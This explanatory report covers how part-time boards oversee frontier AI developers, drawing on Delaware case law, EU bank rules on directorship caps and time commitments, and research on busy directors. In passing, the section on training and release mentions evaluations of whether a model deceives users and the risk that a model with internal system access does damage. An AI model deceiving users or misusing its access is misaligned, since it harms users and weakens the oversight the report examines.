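# Time commitment and capacity of part-time directors overseeing frontier AI companies

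## What are part-time directors of an AI company supposed to oversee?

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company. The developers of frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable AI systems, all have one: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Most of these directors do not work for the company. They serve part-time, often alongside a full-time job elsewhere, and meet a limited number of times a year to question the executives. Banks, airlines and food companies have long had part-time directors too, but those at an AI company oversee a technology that some of its own developers consider a possible danger to the public and that can change considerably between board meetings.

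### What a board does

When Anthropic announced its unusual governance structure in 2023, it also described the ordinary one, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership, above all the chief executive, and the leaders hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta are all incorporated in Delaware. In *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), the state's Supreme Court quoted its corporate statute, which puts a company's business under "the direction of a board of directors". The word "direction" is important because the directors of a large company manage almost nothing themselves.

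A board itself must authorize only a few kinds of acts. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996), then head of Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, named mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Officers and employees decide nearly everything else. Allen added that ordinary decisions made at lower levels of a company can still do it great damage, so a board also has to monitor decisions it does not make.

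Judges rarely second-guess the decisions a board does make. Under the business judgment rule, directors are not liable for a decision that a court finds wrong, or even "stupid", if they reached it by a rational process or in good faith. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law firm's note on a fight over a family company, explains that the rule also protects directors who suspend and then dismiss a chief executive, if they act in good faith and for a rational business purpose.

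Executive directors also have a management job in the company, and the chief executive is usually one of them. Non-executive directors, whom US companies call outside directors, have no such job. Seven of the eight sitting directors of AmSouth, the bank in *Stone v. Ritter*, had never worked there. Companies have non-executive directors so that people who do not depend on the chief executive for a salary can judge the chief executive. But because these directors do not spend the week in the company, they learn about it mainly from board papers, which management mostly writes.

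The law also does not expect non-executives to be experts. Allen quoted a 1920s opinion in which Judge Learned Hand excused Mr. Andrews, a passive director who was poorly suited to the job. Hand wrote, "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors". He saw them as general advisers and thought that stockholders who want better judgment should elect other people.

Boards manage the volume of work partly through committees. A committee is a smaller group of directors that handles one area, such as the accounts or executive pay, meets separately and reports to the full board. The settlement Allen approved in *Caremark* included a typical committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, who would meet at least four times a year to check that the company was obeying a health-care law and report to the board every six months. An AI company's safety committee has the same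 form.

### The duty of oversight

Delaware's courts have decided in a series of lawsuits what directors owe the company when they did not know about a problem. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that, without cause for suspicion, directors need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing by employees. Chancellor William Allen narrowed that holding in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Stockholders had sued the directors for letting it happen. Allen thought the directors had very probably done enough, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system they judge adequate to bring them the right information in time. He left the system's level of detail to their business judgment and said that nobody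 could expect them to know every part of a large enterprise in detail.

The Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter*. Holland wrote that directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases, the person suing must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The AmSouth directors easily met the duty. Their bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions, and the board had not heard about the failures. But the bank had a compliance department of nineteen people, a board committee that reviewed the program every quarter, and an officer who briefed the full board once a year. These arrangements counted as a reporting system, and the court refused to treat a bad outcome as proof of bad faith.

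In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists what the stockholder said was missing before the outbreak, including a board committee on food safety and any procedure for reporting food-safety concerns to the board. Management had seen tests that found listeria in some plants, but the minutes recorded no board discussion of them. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) reports that the court left directors wide discretion over the design of a monitoring system and required only that they "try" to set up a reasonable one at board level. Atkins and Lockwood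 also conclude that boards should act on the warnings they receive.

Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the duty to a far more complicated product, Boeing's 737 Max, in a suit that followed two fatal crashes. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a line of cases in which independent directors may be personally liable for failing to oversee how management handles a company's core risks. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer, because Boeing's outside directors, like an AI company's, could not have checked the engineering themselves.

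Suits over board oversight are still hard to win. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* describes the August 2026 dismissal of a later suit over the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. The Blue Bell case reached trial in February 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) called it the first trial to test the limits of such claims. After testimony closed, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their account of how warnings reached them had "raised the court's eyebrows". Most of the money has come from settlements, including $190 million in a suit against Meta's leaders over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and $111 million in one over opioid shipments by the drug distributor Cencora.

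None of these opinions sets a number of hours. A director can satisfy the duty with a schedule like AmSouth's, four committee reviews and one briefing a year, if the effort is honest. The duty requires only a minimum of good-faith effort, so a director who meets it may still understand very little of what the company is doing. It is also uncertain how a Delaware judge would treat an AI company whose managers had read an alarming test result and kept it to themselves. The listeria reports look like a fair parallel, but food and aircraft makers were subject to detailed safety rules, and AI developers have had fewer. The duty also varies by state. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, and SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Bloomberg Law notes that Texas law presumes that directors act in good faith and requires a plaintiff to show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation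 of law.

### From the decision to train to public release

Allen's list of acts that a board must authorize does not include training a new AI model, unless that amounts to a fundamental change in the business, or releasing one. These decisions go to the board when they cost enough or when the company's own rules require it.

The first decision for directors to oversee is whether to train a model. Management decides how much computing power to use, what data to train on, and what the model is for. Chips and data centers take a long time to order and build, so much of this is fixed early, and the board may in effect have agreed to the model when it approved the capital budget a year or more before. Refusing is least expensive at this stage. Directors could also attach a condition, such as delaying training until the company can protect the finished model from theft. But they have to decide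 before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

The training run then takes weeks or months. Pretraining adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's behavior, so that it learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. In post-training, engineers use examples, ratings and practice tasks to turn the result into an assistant or an agent that carries out work. They save and test copies of the model during the run. A board could ask to be told as soon as a saved copy shows a dangerous ability, and could reserve the right to stop the run. Stopping leaves very expensive hardware idle or sends it to other work, so directors who want this option do better to agree beforehand on what would justify using it.

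Evaluations overlap with training. Some measure what the model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Others test how it behaves, such as whether it deceives users, and others test whether determined users can get around its safeguards. Researchers and managers get the results first, in technical form. A board could decide which tests are compulsory, and it could bring in outside testers. It could also arrange to see findings directly as well as in management's summary, an arrangement Blue Bell's board lacked for the company's listeria tests.

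Employees often start using a new model before its evaluations end, for coding and for research, including research toward its successor. Internal use has no launch date or customer contract that would bring it to the board's attention. It still carries risk, because a thief could steal the weights, and a model with access to the company's systems could do damage inside them. Directors could require certain evaluations to be complete before employees get broad access.

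At public release, the developer opens the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. It usually also issues a system card, a document that reports the model's evaluations and safeguards. A board could approve the release, delay it, or limit it to selected customers. Anthropic used the decision whether to deploy a particular system as its example of a choice in which directors may weigh harm to the public against returns to stockholders. They may do so because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. After release, the company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights.

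A veto at the end of this sequence is weaker in practice than the board's formal powers suggest, because by then the company has spent the money, its staff rely on the model and its customers expect it. Directors who want real influence need to be involved earlier, which means following the work between meetings. How much of that work they see depends partly on each developer's safety framework, which sets out the company's own rules on which capabilities require which safeguards.

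### Who chooses the directors

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX have ordinary corporate boards. Stockholders elect the directors, who oversee AI along with everything else the company does. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX.

OpenAI has a nonprofit parent. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned stock-market listing, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are not directors themselves.

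### Time, knowledge, information and power

A director who fails to stop a bad decision may have lacked any of four things, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest thing a director can lack is time. A director with another job who receives several hundred pages on a Friday and votes on Monday doesn't have enough. A director also needs the knowledge to judge what the pages contain. Someone may read every line of an evaluation and still not notice that the test was too easy or that the testers gave up too soon. Mr. Andrews lacked knowledge, and Hand excused him for it.

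Information is what reaches the director. Blue Bell's board lacked it, and AmSouth's board lacked it on the matter that led to the fines. Power is the ability to change the outcome once a director has understood the problem. An outside director at a founder-controlled company can vote against the founder and lose the seat at the next election. Stockholders are contesting such arrangements in court. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* likens a dispute over Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares to one over a stock restructuring meant to keep Cloudflare's founders in control. The Meta dispute has a hearing in January 2027.

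Time, knowledge, information and power affect one another. A director with more time can learn more by studying the subject, visiting the research teams and asking for documents that nobody thought to send. But extra time gives the director no more power, and it doesn't reliably bring knowledge or information. No committee or procedure put food safety in front of Blue Bell's board, so a director with ten extra days a year might have asked about listeria tests or might have spent those days on sales figures.

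Anthropic's trustees, for example, have a broad right to information, while their power is large but indirect. Under the terms that Anthropic's outside lawyers set out in 2023, the trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect confidential customer data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). They also get advance notice of certain major actions. They can replace directors but cannot themselves halt a training run or a release. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. According to the Anthropic filing, once the listing is complete, a company that the co-founders organized will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election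 of the directors whom the trust does not choose. A trustee who gave up every other job would have more time to use the right to information but no additional powers.

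## How do bank supervisors limit directorships and test directors' time?

Bank supervisors in the European Union count the boards on which a director already sits and ask how many days a year the director will give to the bank. They do this around the time the bank appoints the director, whereas Delaware's judges look at a director's effort only after something has gone wrong and a stockholder has sued.

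### Why the EU acted after 2008

In the financial crisis of 2008, governments rescued banks whose boards had approved or overlooked the risks that ruined them. European lawmakers concluded that many boards had not questioned their executives hard enough. In the preamble to the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, they also blamed the older rules on bank governance, which were very general and mostly voluntary. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the European Banking Authority (EBA) still attribute part of the "excessive and imprudent risk-taking" in finance to weak governance, including too little challenge from those overseeing management, in their guidance for banks and national supervisors (ESMA and EBA, 2026).

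The lawmakers treated lack of time as only one reason a director might fail to challenge a chief executive. Article 91 of the directive requires a board to know enough collectively to understand the bank's main risks, each member to act with independence of mind, and banks to devote money and staff to training. It also requires every director of every bank to commit "sufficient time" to the job. Since July 2014, directors of significant banks have also had to keep within a directorship cap, a legal limit on how many board seats one person may hold at once. In an unofficial opinion that the EBA published, the European Commission's justice department described the aim as prudential, since directors who have enough time and attention for their duties should make the bank less risky.

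### The cap and its counting rules

In the EU, a director of a significant bank may hold at most one executive and two non-executive directorships, or four non-executive directorships. The supervisor may authorize one more non-executive directorship. People who represent a member state on the board are exempt from these limits. Whether a bank is significant depends on its size, its internal organization and the nature and complexity of its business, and national laws define this differently. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has to apply those national laws. According to the ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), countries also differ on what counts as a directorship, so similar candidates can get different results.

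The number of seats that count toward the limit is often much smaller than the number a person holds, because supervisors treat some sets of seats as one, which they call privileged counting. All seats within one corporate group count as a single directorship, as do all seats at banks in the same institutional protection scheme, a mutual-support arrangement among banks. Seats at companies where the bank has a qualifying holding also count together as one. A qualifying holding is at least 10% of a company's capital or votes, or a smaller stake that brings significant influence over its management. This combined seat is counted in addition to the seat at the bank itself, so someone who sits on the bank's board and on the boards of five such companies counts as holding two directorships.

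Seats in organizations that do not pursue predominantly commercial aims do not count toward the limit. The ECB's examples include charities, churches, trade unions, chambers of commerce and non-profit sports associations. They also include a company that only manages a director's private wealth, provided that the director does not have to run it day to day. An organization can do some business and still qualify, as long as its commercial activities do not predominate. It does not matter whether a seat is paid, so an unpaid seat on a company's board counts in full.

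Take an invented director, Clara Winter, who holds seven non-executive posts. The days are her own estimates.

| Post | Effect on the cap | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Significant bank | One directorship for the whole banking group | 35 |
| The bank's leasing subsidiary | Included in the group's directorship | 8 |
| The bank's asset-management subsidiary | Included in the group's directorship | 10 |
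| Payments company, 15% owned by the bank | One directorship for both part-owned companies | 8 |
| Property company, 20% owned by the bank | Included with the payments company | 6 |
| Unrelated carmaker | One directorship | 30 |
| Hospital charity | None | 18 |

Winter has used three of her four places, so she could join another company's board. If the leasing subsidiary made her an executive director, her seat in the banking group would count as executive, because an executive post takes precedence when someone holds both kinds in a group. She would then have one executive and two non-executive directorships, which is the limit.

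A national supervisor asked the EBA about a person who was an executive director of two banks in the same protection scheme and also sat on the boards of five companies in which one of the banks had qualifying holdings. The supervisor got either two directorships or five, depending on which bank did the counting. The EBA replied that the count should start from the director, whose total working time is the same whichever bank reports the posts, and that the seven posts counted as two directorships.

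The same reasoning can also work against a director. The supervisor had described an executive of one bank who was also a non-executive director of a second bank, in which the first had a qualifying holding, and of two unrelated companies. The supervisor thought the person was within the cap when counting from the first bank. The EBA counted one executive and three non-executive directorships, one more than the cap allows, so the person needed authorization for the extra seat.

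National law can tighten the rules. The ECB normally treats all the companies that a parent consolidates in its accounts as one group, but some countries include only those under consolidated banking supervision. There, a seat at a bank-owned business outside that supervision may count as a separate directorship.

Work other than directorships does not count toward the cap. A director may be a full-time surgeon, professor or manager below board level and still take four non-executive seats. Supervisors consider such jobs in their separate assessment of the director's time.

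### How supervisors test time

Article 91 makes the bank primarily responsible for having suitable directors, so the bank assesses the candidate first and then files a questionnaire with the supervisor. The bank and the candidate each estimate how much time the role will take. They list every other post and professional activity, paid or unpaid, with the days it requires, the number of meetings, any work as a chair or committee member, and whether the cap's special counting rules apply. They explain any overlap that saves time, such as seats at two similar subsidiaries. The bank also confirms that the candidate has left room for continuing training and busy periods. The ECB's 2026 *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* (Single Supervisory Mechanism, the euro area's system of bank supervision) adds that the candidate must declare in writing that they have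 enough time for all their posts.

The ECB expects the estimate to cover meetings, preparation, travel, annual training and the time needed to understand the bank's business. It also expects directors to have enough time free to do their job in a restructuring, a merger or a crisis, when the work increases, but it doesn't specify how much. This free time is probably hardest to rely on in a general crisis, when several of a director's companies may need it at once.

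Supervisors then make what the ECB calls a standard assessment, in which they mostly look for warning signs. These include a high total workload across all posts and a declared time commitment well below that of directors at comparable banks. Supervisors also compare the candidate with colleagues on the same board, and a member who plans to give far less time than others in a similar role has to explain why. They check for implausible figures, such as a chair declaring less time than an ordinary member, or a candidate declaring a very different amount of time for the same post than in an earlier application. Poor attendance at past meetings counts against a candidate if the supervisor has the records. Reliance on the counting exemptions also counts against a candidate, because seats that don't count toward the cap still take time.

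If no concerns remain, the assessment ends there. Otherwise the supervisors may ask for more documents and examine the bank, the post and the person in detail. Directors usually need more time for a bank that is large, complex, new, absorbing an acquisition or in a reputational crisis, and may need less for one that has stopped taking new business. Chairing the board or sitting on its committees adds work. Directors will need more days if they require a lot of training and may need fewer if they already know the bank well. The ECB also considers where the companies are, the travel between them and personal circumstances such as a court case. It describes whether each factor raises or lowers the time needed but gives no weights, and no single indicator leads automatically to a refusal.

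Checking directors' total time can reveal overcommitment that the cap misses. Clara Winter estimates that her seven posts take 115 days a year. Suppose she is also a full-time professor and works 220 days a year at the university. Her commitments would then total 335 days, in a year with about 260 weekdays. She would still be one directorship below the cap, but a supervisor who adds up her declarations should at least ask which of the figures is wrong.

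### What a supervisor can require

If the ECB doubts that a director has enough time, it can still approve the appointment and attach a condition, an obligation or a recommendation, which it calls ancillary provisions. A condition might require the director to give up another board seat by a certain date, and the approval stands only if the bank satisfies it. An obligation might require the bank to report on the director's attendance after a year. It is also binding, but the finding that the person is suitable does not depend on it. Recommendations are not binding.

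These tools work differently depending on whether the supervisor reviews directors before or after they are appointed. Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers*, a law firm's note, counted eight countries in the ECB's system where banks had to apply before an appointment and thirteen where they applied only afterward. In those thirteen, a director with too little time might already have been voting when the supervisor objected, and the remedy was to remove the director or correct the problem while they stayed in office. A supervisor will presumably want stronger grounds to remove a sitting director than to reject a candidate.

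In 2018 the ECB attached conditions, obligations or recommendations about time to around one in five of the non-executives it assessed. It reports that in 2024 such provisions made up less than 10% of all the ancillary provisions it imposed. These figures don't show whether concerns about time became less common, because the first is a share of directors and the second is a share of provisions on every subject, including experience and conflicts of interest. For example, if a supervisor assesses 1,000 non-executives and attaches one provision on time to each of 200 of them, the share by the first measure is 20%. If it attaches 2,500 provisions of all kinds that year, those same 200 provisions are only 8% by the second measure.

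The ECB sees the 2024 figure, along with an increase in the days that directors declare, as a sign of a positive trend. It also reports recurring concerns that directors have too many positions, too much total work and too little time for the bank. It says a "non-negligible share" of directors still declare minimal engagement.

### The proposals of February 2026

The ECB applies its procedure within joint guidelines that ESMA and the EBA write for the whole EU. The guidelines needed revision because the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) amended the Capital Requirements Directive. Most of the changes apply from January 2026, and the two agencies published draft revised guidelines on February 25, 2026.

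The draft would not change the cap on directorships or set a minimum number of days. A bank would have to write down the duties of each board position and the time it expects the position to take, including training, and tell the director. It could ask the director to confirm that they have the time. When assessing a person, the bank would consider much the same factors as the ECB, including the bank's size and complexity, travel, scheduled meetings, committee work, non-commercial posts, political activities and published benchmarks. It would also have to consider meetings outside the board's calendar, such as those with supervisors.

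In the draft, ESMA and EBA want banks to monitor and record whether directors commit enough time after their appointment, with preparation, attendance and active involvement in meetings as indicators. A bank would keep a register of each director's outside professional and political positions and reassess the director when a new position might reduce the time they can commit. If a member is absent for a long period, the bank would consider whether the others still have enough time, since they may have to take over the work. Much of this is already in the guidelines that have applied since the end of 2021, so a well-run bank would probably notice little change.

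The EBA (2026) consulted at the same time on a technical standard to make the documents required of large institutions more uniform. According to the summary by Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann in *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment*, a bank would state the minimum annual time for the role, every directorship (including those that don't count toward the cap), the size of each company, and the meetings and extra duties that come with each post.

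In countries that assess directors after appointment, the amended directive also requires large banks to apply at least 30 working days before an executive or the chair of the supervisory side of the board starts. The requirement does not cover ordinary non-executives, whose available time is the most likely to be in doubt.

The consultation closed on May 25, 2026. The EBA (2026) lists seventeen responses, mostly from banking and other financial industry associations. In July the EBA had not yet published final guidelines and still listed the existing ones as in force. Huertas and colleagues expected the new guidelines to apply six months after the agencies published all the translations, and by December 31, 2026 at the latest. By July less than six months remained before that date, so the agencies could no longer allow the full six months and still meet the deadline.

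### The UK, Ireland and the United States

The UK adopted the cap while it was an EU member and kept it in its own rulebooks after leaving. Sir David Walker, whom the government asked to review bank governance after the crisis, recommended in 2009 that letters of appointment for several non-executives on a major bank's board should specify a commitment of at least 30 to 36 days a year. This did not become a statutory minimum. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers listed companies more broadly, a full-time executive should take no more than one non-executive post at a company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest listed companies. Directors should also get the board's approval before accepting further outside appointments. A company may depart from the code if it explains why.

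Ireland acted before the EU did, after one of the most expensive bank rescues of the financial crisis. In 2010 its central bank issued a code that limited directors of major banks and insurers to three seats in such firms, compared with five for directors of smaller ones, and capped their other directorships separately. The largest Irish banks are now also subject to Article 91 and ECB supervision. For investment funds, where a professional director may sit on dozens of boards, the Irish central bank has treated a person with more than 20 directorships and more than 2,000 hours of professional commitments a year as a risk warranting closer attention. The hours threshold is high, since a full-time employee works somewhat fewer than 2,000 hours a year.

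The United States has no equivalent cap for bank directors. A 1978 federal law restricts people from serving at two unaffiliated banks at once, but it is meant to protect competition and does not limit seats outside banking. Regulators review proposed directors in advance mainly when a bank is new or in trouble. The New York Stock Exchange has a rule closer to a time test. If a member of a listed company's audit committee sits on more than three public companies' audit committees, the board must decide whether that person can still serve effectively and disclose its decision. Otherwise, limits come from companies' own policies and from investors, some of whom vote against directors with too many seats.

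### The objections and the supervisors' answers

The cap is a crude measure because it ignores how much time each post takes. Winter's seat at the carmaker takes 30 days and a seat at a dormant company with one meeting a year might take an afternoon, but each would count as one directorship. Her professorship, which takes more time than everything else together, does not count at all. The ECB writes that compliance with the cap alone is "not always sufficient" and that it may question a candidate who holds many posts within the legal limit. But candidates can check a fixed number themselves, and supervisors can enforce it without arguing about how much time a candidate needs for each post. The cap is therefore best understood as an outer limit.

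Critics can also object that the exemptions undermine the limit. A few non-executives in the ECB's latest sample held more than fifteen seats, which is possible only because many seats do not count separately. The group exemption is defensible, since a director who knows the parent bank has less to learn at its subsidiary, and the same papers may serve for both boards. The case is weaker for companies in which the bank owns only 10%, because they may be in different businesses, yet ten of them would still count as one seat. The non-commercial exemption does not reflect workload, since chairing a large hospital charity can be as demanding as sitting on a company board. Supervisors again rely on the time test, for which candidates must declare all these posts. That partly answers the objection, but the exemptions still replace a legal limit with supervisors' discretion for the directors who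 hold the most seats.

Banks have mostly complained that supervisors ask for too much. When the ECB consulted on its revised guide in 2021, the EACB (2021), the association of Europe's co-operative banks, called it "very prescriptive". The ECB's *Feedback statement* (2021) records that some respondents asked whether the rules gave a bank an open-ended first claim on a director's time. Others argued that a big bank with a simple business needs less attention than the size of its balance sheet suggests, and that comparisons with other directors intrude on private life. The ECB replied that it decides each case individually, that comparisons help it treat candidates consistently, and that no comparison is decisive. It conceded little on time commitment. It agreed to accept estimates in days per year without hours per week, and clarified that its list of non-commercial organizations was not exhaustive.

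The same respondents argued that a candidate's estimate of the time needed is very subjective and often impossible to prove with documents. They used this to defend chairs who declare less time than ordinary members, but it also points to a more serious problem, because a supervisor cannot verify an estimate that the bank cannot document. The ECB accepts that the declared figures "may not fully reflect the actual time committed". Its checks can detect a figure that is out of line with other figures, but not a false figure that is in line with them.

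Publishing benchmarks may make false figures harder to detect. The ECB released its first averages of declared time in 2019 so that banks could see whether their directors were giving too little time, and declared time has risen since. Some of the increase may be real work, but every candidate can also see from the averages what number to write down, and the ECB calculates those averages from earlier candidates' unverified declarations. Attendance records and the monitoring that ESMA and the EBA want from banks are better evidence, because they concern what directors did after they took the seat. Still, while a bank can easily record that a director came to a meeting, it has to rely on the director's word or the quality of their questions to judge whether they had read the papers.

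## How much time do part-time directors give, and does it matter?

The best figures on directors' time come from the unverified declarations that euro-area banks file when they appoint a director. In February 2026 the ECB published averages from 4,200 assessments it carried out between early 2022 and early 2025, including 461 for chairs. The assessments cover 692 banks and subsidiaries in all 114 groups that the ECB supervises directly. Non-executive directors declared an average of 28 days a year for the bank, a little over two days a month.

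The ECB's first report, in 2019, used a smaller sample of 586 assessments from 2018.

| Average declared time and seats | 2019 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Days a year for the bank, non-executive directors | 22.2 | 28 |
| Days a year for the bank, chairs | 41.6 | 64.2 or 56.9 |
| Days per board meeting, non-executive directors | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Days per board meeting, chairs | 3.5 | 4.6 |
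| Directorships held, non-executive directors | 3.9 | 4 |
| Days a year for all posts, non-executive directors | 173 | 195.5 |

The 2026 report gives two conflicting figures for chairs in the same paragraph. *Non-executive directors* (Hennes, Janulaitis and colleagues, 2026), the ECB's newsletter article on the study, uses about 64 days. But the report also mentions an increase of 15 days since 2019, which fits only the lower figure.

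### What the averages hide

Directors of big banks give much more time than the average. At banks with assets above €100 billion, they declared 52.7 days a year, up from 37.3 in the 2019 report, and their chairs declared 104, according to Hennes and colleagues. Committee members also give more time. In the 2019 report they declared about 30 days, nearly twice the 15.7 declared by directors without a committee seat.

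The figure for small banks is harder to believe. Directors of banks with less than €2 billion in assets declared 30.3 days, more than the average for all banks, even though the ECB says bank size is one of the main reasons directors give more time. Both averages can be right only if directors at some mid-sized banks declare fewer than 28 days, or if the two averages cover different sets of directors. In 2019 the figure for banks below €3 billion was 13 days. It seems unlikely that directors of small banks more than doubled their work in six years while the overall average rose by a quarter.

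The range of declarations has also narrowed. In the 2019 report, they ranged from 2 to 116 days a year, and about a quarter of directors declared fewer than 10. In the new report, they range from 10 to 60. A sample seven times as large would normally contain more extreme cases, so either the ECB left some out or candidates have stopped declaring very low numbers. Similarly, 37% of directors in the first report declared fewer than two days per board meeting, while the minimum in the second is exactly 2.0. Candidates may be copying the published benchmarks, though a real improvement would produce much the same figures.

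These directors also spend only about one in seven of their working days on the bank. On average they hold four directorships, counting seats in the same group and in non-commercial organizations, and declare 195.5 days a year for all their posts. More than 80% of them hold between one and five directorships, but 4.2% hold between 11 and 15. In the 2019 report, about a quarter declared more than 240 days in total, nearly every weekday of the year, often because they had a full-time job. Someone with that schedule may well find 28 days for planned meetings but will struggle to find ten more in a bad month.

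### Other benchmarks

In July 2009, Sir David Walker's draft review of UK bank governance proposed that every non-executive director of a major bank give 30 to 36 days a year. Critics called this too prescriptive. His final report, *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (2009), kept the figure but lets a bank agree on a lower one with some directors. Pickford, in *Walker*, a law firm's article on the review, approved of the change because directors often get the experience a board needs from their other commitments.

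Walker recommended that the chair of a major bank give the role about two-thirds of their working time and put it ahead of any other business commitment in an emergency. Two-thirds of a 225-day working year is 150 days, far more than the 104 that chairs of the largest euro-area banks declare. Ordinary directors of those banks declare 52.7 days, well above the minimum Walker recommended for them.

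Part-time directors used to spend far less time on the role. *Non-executive directors of European Union financial institutions* (Kenadjian, 2021) cites a 1970s estimate by the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg. He put meetings at 18 or 36 hours a year, depending on how often a board met, and preparation at no more than an hour for each hour of meeting, which adds up to at most five to nine working days a year. By the 2010s, US public-company directors surveyed by the National Association of Corporate Directors were reporting an average of about 250 hours a year, or about 31 eight-hour days. Bank directors' declarations are therefore broadly in line with what directors elsewhere report, though those directors are also estimating their own time.

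### Why busy directors are hard to study

Researchers rarely know how many hours a director works, so most count board seats instead. They usually call a director busy if he or she sits on three or more boards, and check whether companies with busy directors do worse.

However, companies do not fill board seats at random. *Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard, 2003) found that directors whose companies had been more profitable held more seats and were more likely to gain another. Busy directors may therefore be more able but have less time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?* (2018) adds that seats on several boards bring useful connections, through which information and resources pass between companies.

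Suppose an unusually able director makes a company worth 3% more than an average director would, but also sits on three other boards, which leaves less time for the company and lowers its value by 2%. The company would still be worth 1% more than its rivals. A researcher who compared them would conclude that busyness does no harm, even though the company would gain if its director resigned from the other boards.

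The error can also go the other way. A domineering chief executive may prefer directors who are too busy to interfere, and the company may then do badly because of the chief executive. The directors' busyness would be a symptom of poor governance, and limiting the number of board seats they hold would not fix the governance.

### Comparing busy boards with others

Ferris and colleagues studied 3,190 US companies with at least $100 million in assets in 1995. Only about 16% of the directors held more than one board seat in the sample. In their main test, they related the number of seats each company's directors held in 1995 to its market-to-book ratio two years later. This ratio compares investors' valuation of a company with the value of its assets in the accounts, so a higher ratio suggests that investors expect management to use the assets well. Companies with busier directors had slightly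 higher ratios, but the difference was not statistically significant.

They also looked at 291 announcements that a director with three or more seats was joining a board. Share prices hardly moved on average, but rose by 2.1% in the 41 cases where the board previously had no such director. Among large companies, outside directors with three or more seats served on 1.69 committees each, compared with 1.39 for the others, and had more committee meetings to attend. Companies with busier directors did not face more lawsuits for securities fraud.

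The committee result is only partial evidence against the charge that busy directors avoid work. It is based on which committees a director belonged to and how often those committees met. Ferris and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how hard anyone worked, and a director can sit on three committees without preparing for any of them.

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, reached the opposite conclusion using data on 508 large US industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They compared each company with itself over several years, which removes the effect of constant differences between companies, such as their history or line of business. They called a board busy if at least half of its outside directors held three or more board seats, which was true of about a fifth of the boards. A company's market-to-book ratio was about 0.04 lower when its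 board was busy. For a company that investors value at 1.5 times its assets, that is a difference of just under 3%. Return on assets, which is roughly profit as a share of everything the company owns, was 0.24 percentage points lower, which they describe as not particularly large.

Their result on dismissals bears more directly on oversight. When a company's return on assets fell by 50% relative to its industry, the chance that the board would force out the chief executive rose by 3.5 percentage points on boards where most outside directors were not busy, but by only 0.6 points on boards where most were. But the sample contained only 58 forced departures, so a few different decisions could have changed the estimate considerably.

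The two studies disagree partly because they measure busyness differently. In 1993 the outside directors of the casino company MGM Grand held 3.66 board seats on average, but only because one of the three sat on eight boards. At Clorox, which makes household products, the average was 2.66, yet half the outside directors held three or more seats. MGM Grand's board is busier by the average, but Fich and Shivdasani's measure counts only Clorox's as busy. When they used averages on their own data, they found no significant effect either. Their measure seems better for judging oversight, since a board with one overcommitted member still has others who can do the work. Their result would be more convincing if both measures had given the same answer.

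*Going Overboard?* attributes the disagreement in the literature to differences in the companies studied and in statistical design, and finds that comparing each company with itself over time greatly changes the conclusions. On balance, its evidence suggests that companies with busy boards perform worse. This comparison still doesn't fully control for directors' talent, because a company's directors and their ability change over time.

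### Young companies may be different

*Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2011) studied venture-backed companies that had recently gone public and found that 49% had busy boards. This was partly because venture capitalists often sit on the boards of many companies they have invested in, but 30% of the other directors also served on three or more boards. The study found no evidence that busy boards harmed these companies, and busy boards seemed to raise the value of those with the most to gain from advice.

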